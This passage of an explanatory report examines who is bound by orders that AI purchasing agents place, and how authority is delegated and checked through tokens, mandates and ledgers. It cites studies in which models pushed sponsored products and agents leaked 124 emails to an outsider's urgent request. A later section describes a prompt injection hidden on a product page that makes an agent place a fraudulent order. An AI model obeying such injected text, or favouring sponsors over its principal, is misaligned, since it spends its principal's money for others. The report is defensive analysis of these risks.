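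When the supplier does not know the limit, the hospital should normally pay. It chose the agent, set its limit and kept that limit private, so it was in the best position to prevent the loss. A secret instruction to a human buyer would not protect the hospital either. The hospital might not have to pay if the order was plainly absurd, such as €700,000 of gloves for a small clinic, because the supplier should have suspected a mistake.

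Knowing that the buyer's representative is synthetic makes no difference to the €4,200 order and little to the €7,000 order when the supplier knows the limit. It matters most when the supplier has to judge an unfamiliar order without knowing the limit, and it can affect that judgement in several ways:

- A job title such as "head of purchasing" suggests certain customary powers. An AI agent has no such title, so the supplier has to look at what the hospital has told it and which orders the hospital has paid for.
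- The supplier may reasonably assume that software enforces the agent's spending limit, which would make an order for €7,000 look more reliable than the same order from a person.
- AI agents make mistakes that people rarely make, such as reading a box of 100 gloves as a single glove. An order for a hundred times the usual quantity should therefore worry a supplier more if it knows that a machine placed it.

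The AI notice should make the supplier more alert to strange orders, but it does not require the supplier to doubt ordinary ones. The Moffatt and Google rulings support this, though both concerned false information given to the public rather than orders between businesses. The EU guidelines call for the agent to state that it acts for the hospital, but this statement cannot create apparent authority, which must come from the hospital's conduct. An order with a signature that can be verified with the hospital's published key is much better evidence of authority.

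The hospital and the supplier can avoid most of this uncertainty by agreeing on the consequences beforehand. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, have drafted clauses for the European Law Institute, in collaboration with UNCITRAL. The institute has not yet adopted the draft, which is dated 28 May. The party using an automated system normally bears the effects of its actions, with four options for unexpected ones:

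- The action does not bind that party.
- That party can object promptly, and the two sides review the action together.
- The action does not bind that party, which must promptly give notice, but it can choose to accept the action instead.
- The action binds that party unless it promptly gives notice that it rejects it.

The last option suits the supplier best, because it can ship the goods once the time for objecting has passed. The parties should define "prompt", since gloves may leave the warehouse within an hour. They should also define "unexpected" carefully. One definition covers any departure from the settings the user has chosen in accordance with the contract. Under that definition, if the contract let the hospital choose its own limit without telling the supplier, the hospital could escape a €7,000 order that would otherwise bind it.

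### Kolt's analysis and its critics

Agency law may also help people govern AI agents, even if it does not literally apply to them. Kolt combines it with the economics of principal-agent problems, which studies what goes wrong when someone delegates work to another person whose knowledge and aims differ from theirs. One of his examples is an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves out which products the agent may sell, how it may advertise them and when it should ask before acting.

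Kolt examines four problems, all of which the hospital could encounter:

- **Information.** The agent may have compared forty price lists that no employee has read, so the hospital cannot easily tell whether it chose well.
- **Authority.** An instruction to "keep enough gloves in stock" does not settle whether the agent may sign a two-year contract to get a discount.
- **Loyalty.** The firm that supplies the agent may earn a commission from certain sellers.
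- **Delegation.** The agent may create other agents or hire people, and it is unclear whether these must report to the hospital or only to the agent.

Legally, a human agent should interpret instructions reasonably and sometimes ask what the principal wants. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their principal's goals, so that they ask more often. But he doubts that the usual remedies will work, because a bonus may not motivate an AI agent, a supervisor cannot follow thousands of decisions a minute, and nobody can fine a program. He therefore wants agents that take account of people other than their users, more visibility into how companies build and run agents, and rules that divide liability among those companies and their users.

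Some legal scholars find the comparison unhelpful. Kolt cites Simon Chesterman, who argues that it fails just when AI systems become most troublesome. A principal is generally not liable when an agent exceeds its actual and apparent authority, so applying agency law literally could excuse the hospital and leave the blame with a machine that cannot pay. Others think the case for using agency law grows stronger as systems become more autonomous.

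The most detailed criticism comes from Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*. They argue that agency law assumes one principal and one agent, whereas a model's trainer, its host, the application's developer and the user all shape what an AI agent does. They also think AI agents cannot fulfil an agent's duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. They cite a test of 23 language models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. In another study, an outsider's urgent request led AI agents to disclose 124 emails containing sensitive personal data. Finally, they argue that the threat of a lawsuit cannot deter an AI agent.

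These objections count against making AI agents legal agents, which Kolt does not propose. He uses agency law to identify problems and agrees that its remedies fall short. The objections also matter less to the supplier than to the hospital, because an agent's duties protect its principal. A human buyer who takes bribes can still bind her employer to a contract with an honest supplier. The supplier's own conduct matters more. If the supplier hid text on its website that tricked the hospital's agent into doubling the order, it could not reasonably claim to have relied on that order.

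### Making the agent a legal person

Another answer would be to make the AI agent itself liable. The law professor Lawrence Solum asked in 1992 whether an AI system could be a legal person. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. The idea has a precedent in companies, which are legal persons despite having no minds of their own.

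If agents had legal personality, a supplier that could not hold the hospital to the €7,000 order could claim its loss from the hospital's agent, provided the agent had its own funds or insurance. But legal personality would also give the hospital and the software firm a way to avoid paying. They could create an agent with only €100, let it make risky deals, and tell creditors to sue the agent. MJ Rathbun's operator would also have had a stronger excuse. The law would therefore need to require insurance or a minimum fund, set out how creditors could sue the people behind an agent that could not pay, and settle whether a copied agent shared the original's money and debts.

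Several US states have instead ruled out legal personality for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The Idaho and Utah laws prevent government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood*. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. In April, Tennessee's legislature sent its governor a bill that excludes AI from the definition of a "natural person", according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026).

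These laws would not affect the hospital's order, since contract law already treats an agent's actions as those of whoever uses it. They would mainly stop anyone from creating an AI system that takes on debts in its own name. A ban on personality keeps a person or an organisation responsible, but does not by itself determine whether that is the developer, the operator or the user. Ohio's proposed law partly addresses this by placing duties on developers, manufacturers and owners, according to Meeker (2025), in *Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement*.

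A ban may also be easier to avoid than its supporters expect. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that existing US company law could let an AI system run a company with no human members. The company, not the AI system, would then be the legal person, so a law aimed only at AI systems might not prevent this arrangement.

The Regulatory Review objects that the bans permanently settle the question of personhood while research on AI minds continues, but a legislature can repeal its own laws. The objection applies better to the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* (2025), which would also declare AI systems "nonsentient". Ohio could make owners and developers responsible without deciding whether a system can feel anything, because that has no bearing on who pays for the gloves.

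## How authority is delegated to an agent and checked

Contract law decides who pays for an order once something has gone wrong, but a supplier wants to know before shipping the gloves whether the hospital's agent may buy them. South and colleagues divide that task into authentication, authorisation and auditability. Authentication confirms who or what is asking, and authorisation determines what the asker may do. Auditability lets all parties check later that the claims and credentials they relied on haven't been altered. A signed web request authenticates the hospital's agent, but it doesn't authorise an order for €7,000. To authorise such orders, South and colleagues propose authenticated delegation, in which a person signs a permission that third parties can verify.

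### An agent with a borrowed password

The quickest way to give an agent access is to hand it an employee's password. If the hospital's head of purchasing does this, the supplier's shop treats the agent as her and records that she ordered gloves at 02:14 on a Sunday. South (2025) calls this impersonation in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a report for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used log-in standard. Many services record an agent's requests exactly as they record the user's own.

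| | Agent uses her password | Agent uses a delegated credential |
|---|---|---|
| Name in the supplier's log | Hers | Hers and the agent's |
| What the agent can do | Everything she can, including changing the delivery address | Only what the credential allows |
| How the hospital stops the agent | It changes the password, which also locks out her other programs | It cancels the credential |

South recommends access tokens with one field for the user who gave the authority and another for the agent using it. An auditor could then tell which orders the user placed herself. The tokens help only if the agent presents them, and an agent that clicks through a website in the user's own browser, as Perplexity's Comet does, bypasses them.

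### Three linked tokens

The scheme of South and colleagues extends OAuth 2.0, a common standard for access tokens, and OpenID Connect, which adds information about who logged in. An OpenID provider handles the log-in. It can be a company such as Google or, for the hospital, its own staff log-in system. Delegation then works like this:

1. The head of purchasing logs in, and the provider signs a user token that identifies her.
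2. She registers the agent with the provider. An agent token gives its identifier and can list its abilities and known weaknesses.
3. She signs a delegation token. It refers to the other two tokens, for example by their hashes, and states the scope, the expiry date and where to check whether she has cancelled it.
4. The agent presents the tokens with its order. The supplier's software checks the signatures, the links between the tokens, the expiry date, any cancellation and the scope.

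The links stop a thief from combining her genuine delegation with another agent's genuine token. But the tokens don't prove that she had €5,000 of spending authority to delegate. If the hospital lets her spend only €2,000, the supplier would still see three valid tokens, even though she had no power to approve the order. The supplier therefore also needs evidence of her own authority.

The scope is harder to write than the rest. People tend to give instructions such as "keep the wards stocked, but don't overspend", which ordinary software cannot enforce. South and colleagues recommend rules about resources, such as which accounts, websites and files the agent may use, because software can apply these reliably. A language model can draft the rules from a plain instruction for a person to correct and approve. If the instruction mentions "our usual suppliers", the model might include a firm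 that the hospital dropped last month, and the head of purchasing has to notice the mistake. She is more likely to miss it if the rules are long.

The supplier could also check a verifiable credential, a signed statement that the agent carries. Software can verify the signature without asking a central provider, which is better for privacy. South and colleagues point out that OpenID Connect already has well-tested ways to renew and cancel tokens, and that a system based only on verifiable credentials would have to reproduce them. They expect many organisations to combine the two.

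### The hospital's budget

Suppose the agent may spend up to €5,000 per order and €20,000 a month. A supplier can check the per-order limit itself because it has both the order and the token, but it can't check the monthly limit because it doesn't know what the agent has bought elsewhere. So the hospital, or a payment company working for it, must keep a shared ledger that every order has to pass through.

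By the middle of December the agent has spent €10,000. It creates a sub-agent to buy masks and gives it €1,000 of the remaining budget. The ledger sets this money aside, which leaves the agent with €9,000. Five orders then arrive one after another:

| Buyer | Amount | Within €5,000 per order? | Buyer's remaining budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | €4,200 | Yes | €9,000 | Accepted |
| Agent | €5,600 | No | €4,800 | Refused |
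| Agent | €4,900 | Yes | €4,800 | Refused |
| Sub-agent | €800 | Yes | €1,000 | Accepted |
| Sub-agent | €300 | Yes | €200 | Refused |

A supplier that checked only the token would have accepted the order for €4,900. The sub-agent's €1,000 limit has the same weakness, because if three suppliers each check it separately, the sub-agent can spend €3,000.

Even with a ledger, an agent can overspend when two orders arrive at once. Suppose the agent orders gloves for €3,000 from one supplier and syringes for €3,000 from another in the same second. Both orders are checked against a balance of €4,800, both pass, and the hospital has committed €21,200 of its €20,000. In *Provable Authority* (2026), Blackburn, Hines and colleagues describe how the Authority Protocol, designed by their company ChainIT, prevents this. The ledger handles competing requests one at a time and reserves the money before approving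 each one. The first order would reserve €3,000, leaving only €1,800, so the second would fail.

The ledger must release the money if a supplier turns out to have no syringes. If the connection drops just after the agent sends an order, the protocol requires the system to check whether the order went through before trying again, since otherwise the hospital could receive two deliveries.

### Sub-agents and revocation

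Delegation should only narrow authority. If the agent signed a token that allowed its sub-agent €6,000 per order, the signature would be genuine, but the supplier should refuse the order because the agent itself may spend only €5,000. To notice this, the supplier has to check the whole chain from the hospital to the agent to the sub-agent. This is harder when the chain crosses organisations, because each may use a different identity system. In Blackburn and colleagues' main example, the agent is not allowed to delegate at all, which avoids the problem but rules out specialised sub-agents.

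South describes two ways to create the narrower token. The agent can get it from the hospital's authorisation server. This takes an extra request each time, but the server then has a record of the sub-agent and can cancel its token too. With newer formats called macaroons and Biscuits, the agent can instead add restrictions to its own token and pass it on without contacting the server. This is faster and suits large, changing groups of agents, but the hospital may not know that the sub-agent exists.

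Suppose the hospital discovers that someone has tampered with the agent and cancels its authority. A supplier that asks the hospital's server about every order will refuse the sub-agent's next one, provided the server has cancelled both the agent's token and the sub-agent's. A supplier that checks only signatures will keep accepting the sub-agent's orders until its token expires. South considers revocation in such chains a "largely unsolved" problem. One partial remedy is a standard that lets identity providers quickly notify other services when they cancel someone's access.

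Many suppliers will choose something in between and keep a recent copy of the list of cancelled tokens. Blackburn and colleagues would accept a copy only while its age is below the stricter of two limits, one based on the risk of the transaction and one set by policy. If the limit is an hour for a small order and 15 minutes under the hospital's policy, a copy made at 09:50 is usable until 10:05. The sub-agent's orders could therefore still pass for five minutes. The protocol requires a live check for a new payee or a large sum.

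Some delay is hard to avoid, so the hospital should limit the harm a cancelled token can cause. South suggests letting a credential work only a fixed number of times. The ledger also helps, because the sub-agent has only €200 left to spend. The hospital must also delete the agent's registration once it no longer needs the agent. Otherwise the agent stays on other systems' access lists, and somebody could revive it later.

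### Payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, records a user's consent in signed documents called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the user is buying, and a linked payment mandate covers how the user pays. According to the payments company Eco, the agent sends the payment mandate to the company that holds the user's payment details, which checks it and returns a payment credential. The agent then gives this credential and the checkout mandate to the merchant. The merchant confirms that the checkout is the one it created and takes the payment, and two receipts complete the record.

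The supplier, as the merchant, signs the checkout before the hospital's side does. Under the specification of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping standard that works with AP2, the buyer's signature also covers the merchant's. The supplier therefore cannot raise the price afterwards, and the hospital cannot claim that it agreed to a different basket.

If nobody is available to approve the purchase, the user signs open mandates in advance. These contain conditions instead of a finished basket, such as which merchants the agent may use and which items it may buy. The hospital could name three suppliers and allow only gloves. An open mandate is weaker evidence than a mandate for one basket, because it shows only that the purchase met the hospital's conditions, not that the hospital approved these boxes at this price.

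Blackburn and colleagues mention a proposed addition to AP2 that would make each mandate single-use, because an attacker might otherwise replay one while several requests are in progress. According to AP2's website, working groups of the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, will continue developing the standard.

Merchants, banks and card networks do not routinely exchange information about what a customer allowed an agent to do. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which maintains the standards for chip cards, is developing a way for all three to access this information. A bank handling a disputed payment could then check the purchase against what the customer allowed.

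### Binding Agent ID

A key stays valid no matter which program uses it, so in *Binding Agent ID*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to tie each action to a particular owner and program.

The owner first stores a template of their face in the agent's settings and registers the agent on a blockchain. The agent's identifier includes separate hashes of its program and settings, so changing either produces a mismatch. To give the agent a task, the owner passes a face check and signs a credential that states the task, scope and expiry date. The agent then produces a zero-knowledge proof that the owner passed the check, that its settings match the registered ones and that the registered program carried out each step. Each new proof also confirms the previous one, so nobody can leave out a step or change the order.

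These proofs take much longer to make than to check. On an ordinary Apple laptop, the face check took 15 seconds to prove, the settings 31 seconds, and each turn of a conversation about 40 seconds. A three-turn exchange would therefore need more than two and a half minutes of computing, which would be acceptable for a glove order but too slow for a phone call. The other party could check each turn's proof in less than a tenth of a second.

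The proof covers the program that runs the agent, but the language model usually runs on another company's server. For the model, the proof can show only that an answer came from that server, so the company could replace the model without invalidating the proof. The face check also suits a person better than an institution. If the hospital's agent recognises only the head of purchasing, her colleagues cannot start a task while she is on holiday.

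### The Authority Protocol

Blackburn and colleagues start from the organisation's record of who may do what. In their example, a company's governing body lets its finance director, Jane, approve payments of up to $100,000, with a second approver required above $25,000. It also allows her to delegate up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 a month to a purchasing agent, for approved cloud-service suppliers only. The agent's permission refers to the company's record, so a supplier can check whether Jane had the power to grant it, which the three tokens alone don't allow.

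The agent never holds the bank log-in. For each payment, the system computes a hash of the details, including the payee, account, amount and currency. It checks the agent's permission, reserves the money and issues a credential that works only once and only for this payment. The software that sends the payment to the bank then recomputes the hash from the actual instruction. If a fraudster has changed the account number since the approval, the two hashes differ and the payment stops.

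The agent pays a $3,800 invoice from a known supplier without human involvement. If it proposes paying $50,000 to a new supplier, Jane and a second approver must both approve the same hash. Their approval covers only this payment, and the agent's own limit stays at $5,000.

This design is the most complete of the three for an institution, but the paper is a company's description of its own system and reports no tests. Banks and card networks don't accept the credentials directly, so each needs an adapter. The other parties must also trust ChainIT's keys, and Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that a break-in at ChainIT would defeat the protections.

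| | AP2 mandates | Binding Agent ID | Authority Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants the authority | The user | The agent's owner, after a face check | A person whose powers the organisation has recorded |
| What the signature covers | One basket and its payment, or conditions for a later purchase | The task, scope and expiry date | The exact payment |
| When the check happens | Before the payment company releases a credential, and again at the merchant | Before the other party deals with the agent | Before the system issues the credential, and again just before payment |
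| Evidence that remains | Mandates and receipts | The credential, the proof of what ran and the blockchain entry | A linked record of every step, including refusals |

For routine purchases from a supplier it knows, the hospital needs the limits and the ledger most. Proof of which program is running would be more useful when the supplier has approved one particular version of an agent and wants to be sure it is still dealing with that version.

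### The EU's identity wallets

All these designs have to establish who the principal is. The Commission's guidelines mention digital identity wallets as one way for an agent to disclose its principal verifiably. A wallet is an app that holds signed credentials and lets its user choose which details to reveal. *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the European wallet project WE BUILD and the FIDO Alliance regard the EU's wallets as a foundation for trust in AI agents.

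A wallet could prove that the delegation comes from the hospital and not from a fraudster with a similar web address. But *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* notes that the EU designed its wallets for people and businesses, with no standard way to link an agent to its principal. The hospital would still need a separate delegation token. Choosing what the wallet reveals also works badly for an agent that makes thousands of decisions, unless the hospital sets the rules in advance.

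The wallets also have a privacy weakness. Under EU law, credential issuers need permission to track how people use their credentials. But in the current formats, a credential carries the same issuer signature every time the user presents it, so an issuer could recognise the user if a shop passed the signature back. This criticism comes from the builders of a rival Chinese system, but anyone can check it against the published formats.

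### What a valid token cannot show

A token shows that the hospital permitted a kind of purchase, but the agent can still place an order the hospital didn't want. Suppose it orders 600 boxes of size XL gloves for a ward where nearly everyone wears M. The supplier is on the approved list and the €4,200 total is within the limit, so every check succeeds. A narrower scope would catch some of these errors. But if the hospital had to specify every size and quantity, it would be doing the agent's work itself, and its specifications would soon be out of date.

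Manipulated input is more dangerous, because it can make an agent use genuine authority for somebody else's purposes. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a product page. The attacker might write that the hospital's contract requires a €4,900 "handling package". The agent places the order with its own valid token, under the limit, so the supplier's software has no basis for rejecting it. Checking the operator stops a stranger at the keyboard but not this attack, because the agent reads the product page after its rightful owner has passed the check. Lin and colleagues nonetheless argue that checking the operator protects an agent against injected commands.

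The best protection is a limit that the agent cannot bypass. South and colleagues emphasise that ordinary software should enforce the rules on resources, so that a deceived model still cannot break them. Without a list of approved suppliers, the attacker could take whatever remains of the month's €20,000, whereas with one the attacker would have to be a listed supplier or break into a listed supplier's website. The software that drafts the rules also needs protection, since hidden text could cause a model to write a wider permission than its user intended.

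Human approval becomes less useful for solving both problems when people have to give it constantly. South gives the example of an advertising agent that turns one instruction to move a budget into hundreds of separate actions within seconds. Nobody can assess that many requests, so people start approving them by reflex.

It is better to ask for approval only when an order is unusual. The hospital could let orders within the rules go through and require approval for a new supplier, changed bank details or an amount over the limit. The request should go to a separate device, such as the head of purchasing's phone, and show the actual payee and amount, since the agent's own summary could be wrong. It is hard to tell which orders are unusual, and a clever attacker will try to make a fraudulent order look routine.

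Today's standards work best inside one organisation, where the same people control the agents, the log-ins and the rules. South finds them much weaker between organisations, and no widely used protocol supports an agent that serves a whole team whose members have different permissions. If a nurse and the head of purchasing both instruct a hospital's agent in one chat, the agent may use the head of purchasing's authority to carry out the nurse's request.

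### Accountability against privacy

A token that contains more detail is easier to check but discloses more to whoever reads it. A supplier that can see the hospital's €5,000 limit has a reason to quote €4,990. The hospital could avoid this by proving that the order is within the limit without revealing the figure. Zero-knowledge methods can do this, though South and colleagues consider them hard to combine with existing identity standards. An OpenID provider can learn even more than a supplier, because it can see every service where the agent logs in. South and colleagues suggest giving each service a different pseudonym for the same user, which stops services from comparing records but complicates the system.

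China's identity layer for agents goes further and hides the principal's name from every business. Its builders and operators wrote *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* before its launch, which they planned for the third quarter of 2026, so the paper contains no results from actual use. The system divides the records between two state bodies:

- The Ministry of Public Security checks a person's identity once, including their face, and keeps the name next to a reference number.
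- The State Information Center receives the reference number without the name. It records which agents belong to that number and gives each a credential.

A website can check that an agent has a verified principal and keep a record of the visit, but it doesn't learn who the principal is. To trace an agent to its principal, a legal authority must first compel the State Information Center to hand over the reference number and then compel the ministry to match it to a name. A thief who broke into only one of the two couldn't link agents to names.

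This protects people well against companies but poorly against the state. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* acknowledges that the Chinese state can compel both bodies and that no technical barrier prevents misuse. The system does not notify the person traced. Each body may keep a log of its own step, but no overseer can currently combine the two logs to review a complete trace. Because the remaining safeguards are all institutional, it matters a great deal whether Chinese courts restrain the authorities enough to make the arrangement acceptable. The paper leaves this question open.

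Under this system, a victim such as Scott Shambaugh could not have looked up who ran the agent MJ Rathbun. He would have had to persuade an authority to trace it, and the trace might have led to the wrong person, because someone can pay a stranger to pass the face check once and then link any number of agents to that stranger. Registration is also voluntary, so an operator can avoid it wherever websites don't ask for the credential.

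Privacy from companies is not complete either. Each agent uses the same public address everywhere, so websites could pool their records and build a profile of it. If an agent books one family's dental appointments, for example, those records would identify whose agent it is without any help from the state.

The system allows a sub-agent to share its parent's key. A supplier receiving a €3,000 order from the hospital therefore could not tell whether it came from the agent, which is allowed to place it, or from the sub-agent, which may spend only €1,000. Cancelling the shared credential would stop both. Giving each sub-agent its own key would require a separate registration step.

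The hospital needs this anonymity less than a private person does. An organisation's identity is mostly public already, and a supplier needs a name and an address to deliver gloves. But the hospital may want to keep its budget, its prices and the names of its other suppliers private.
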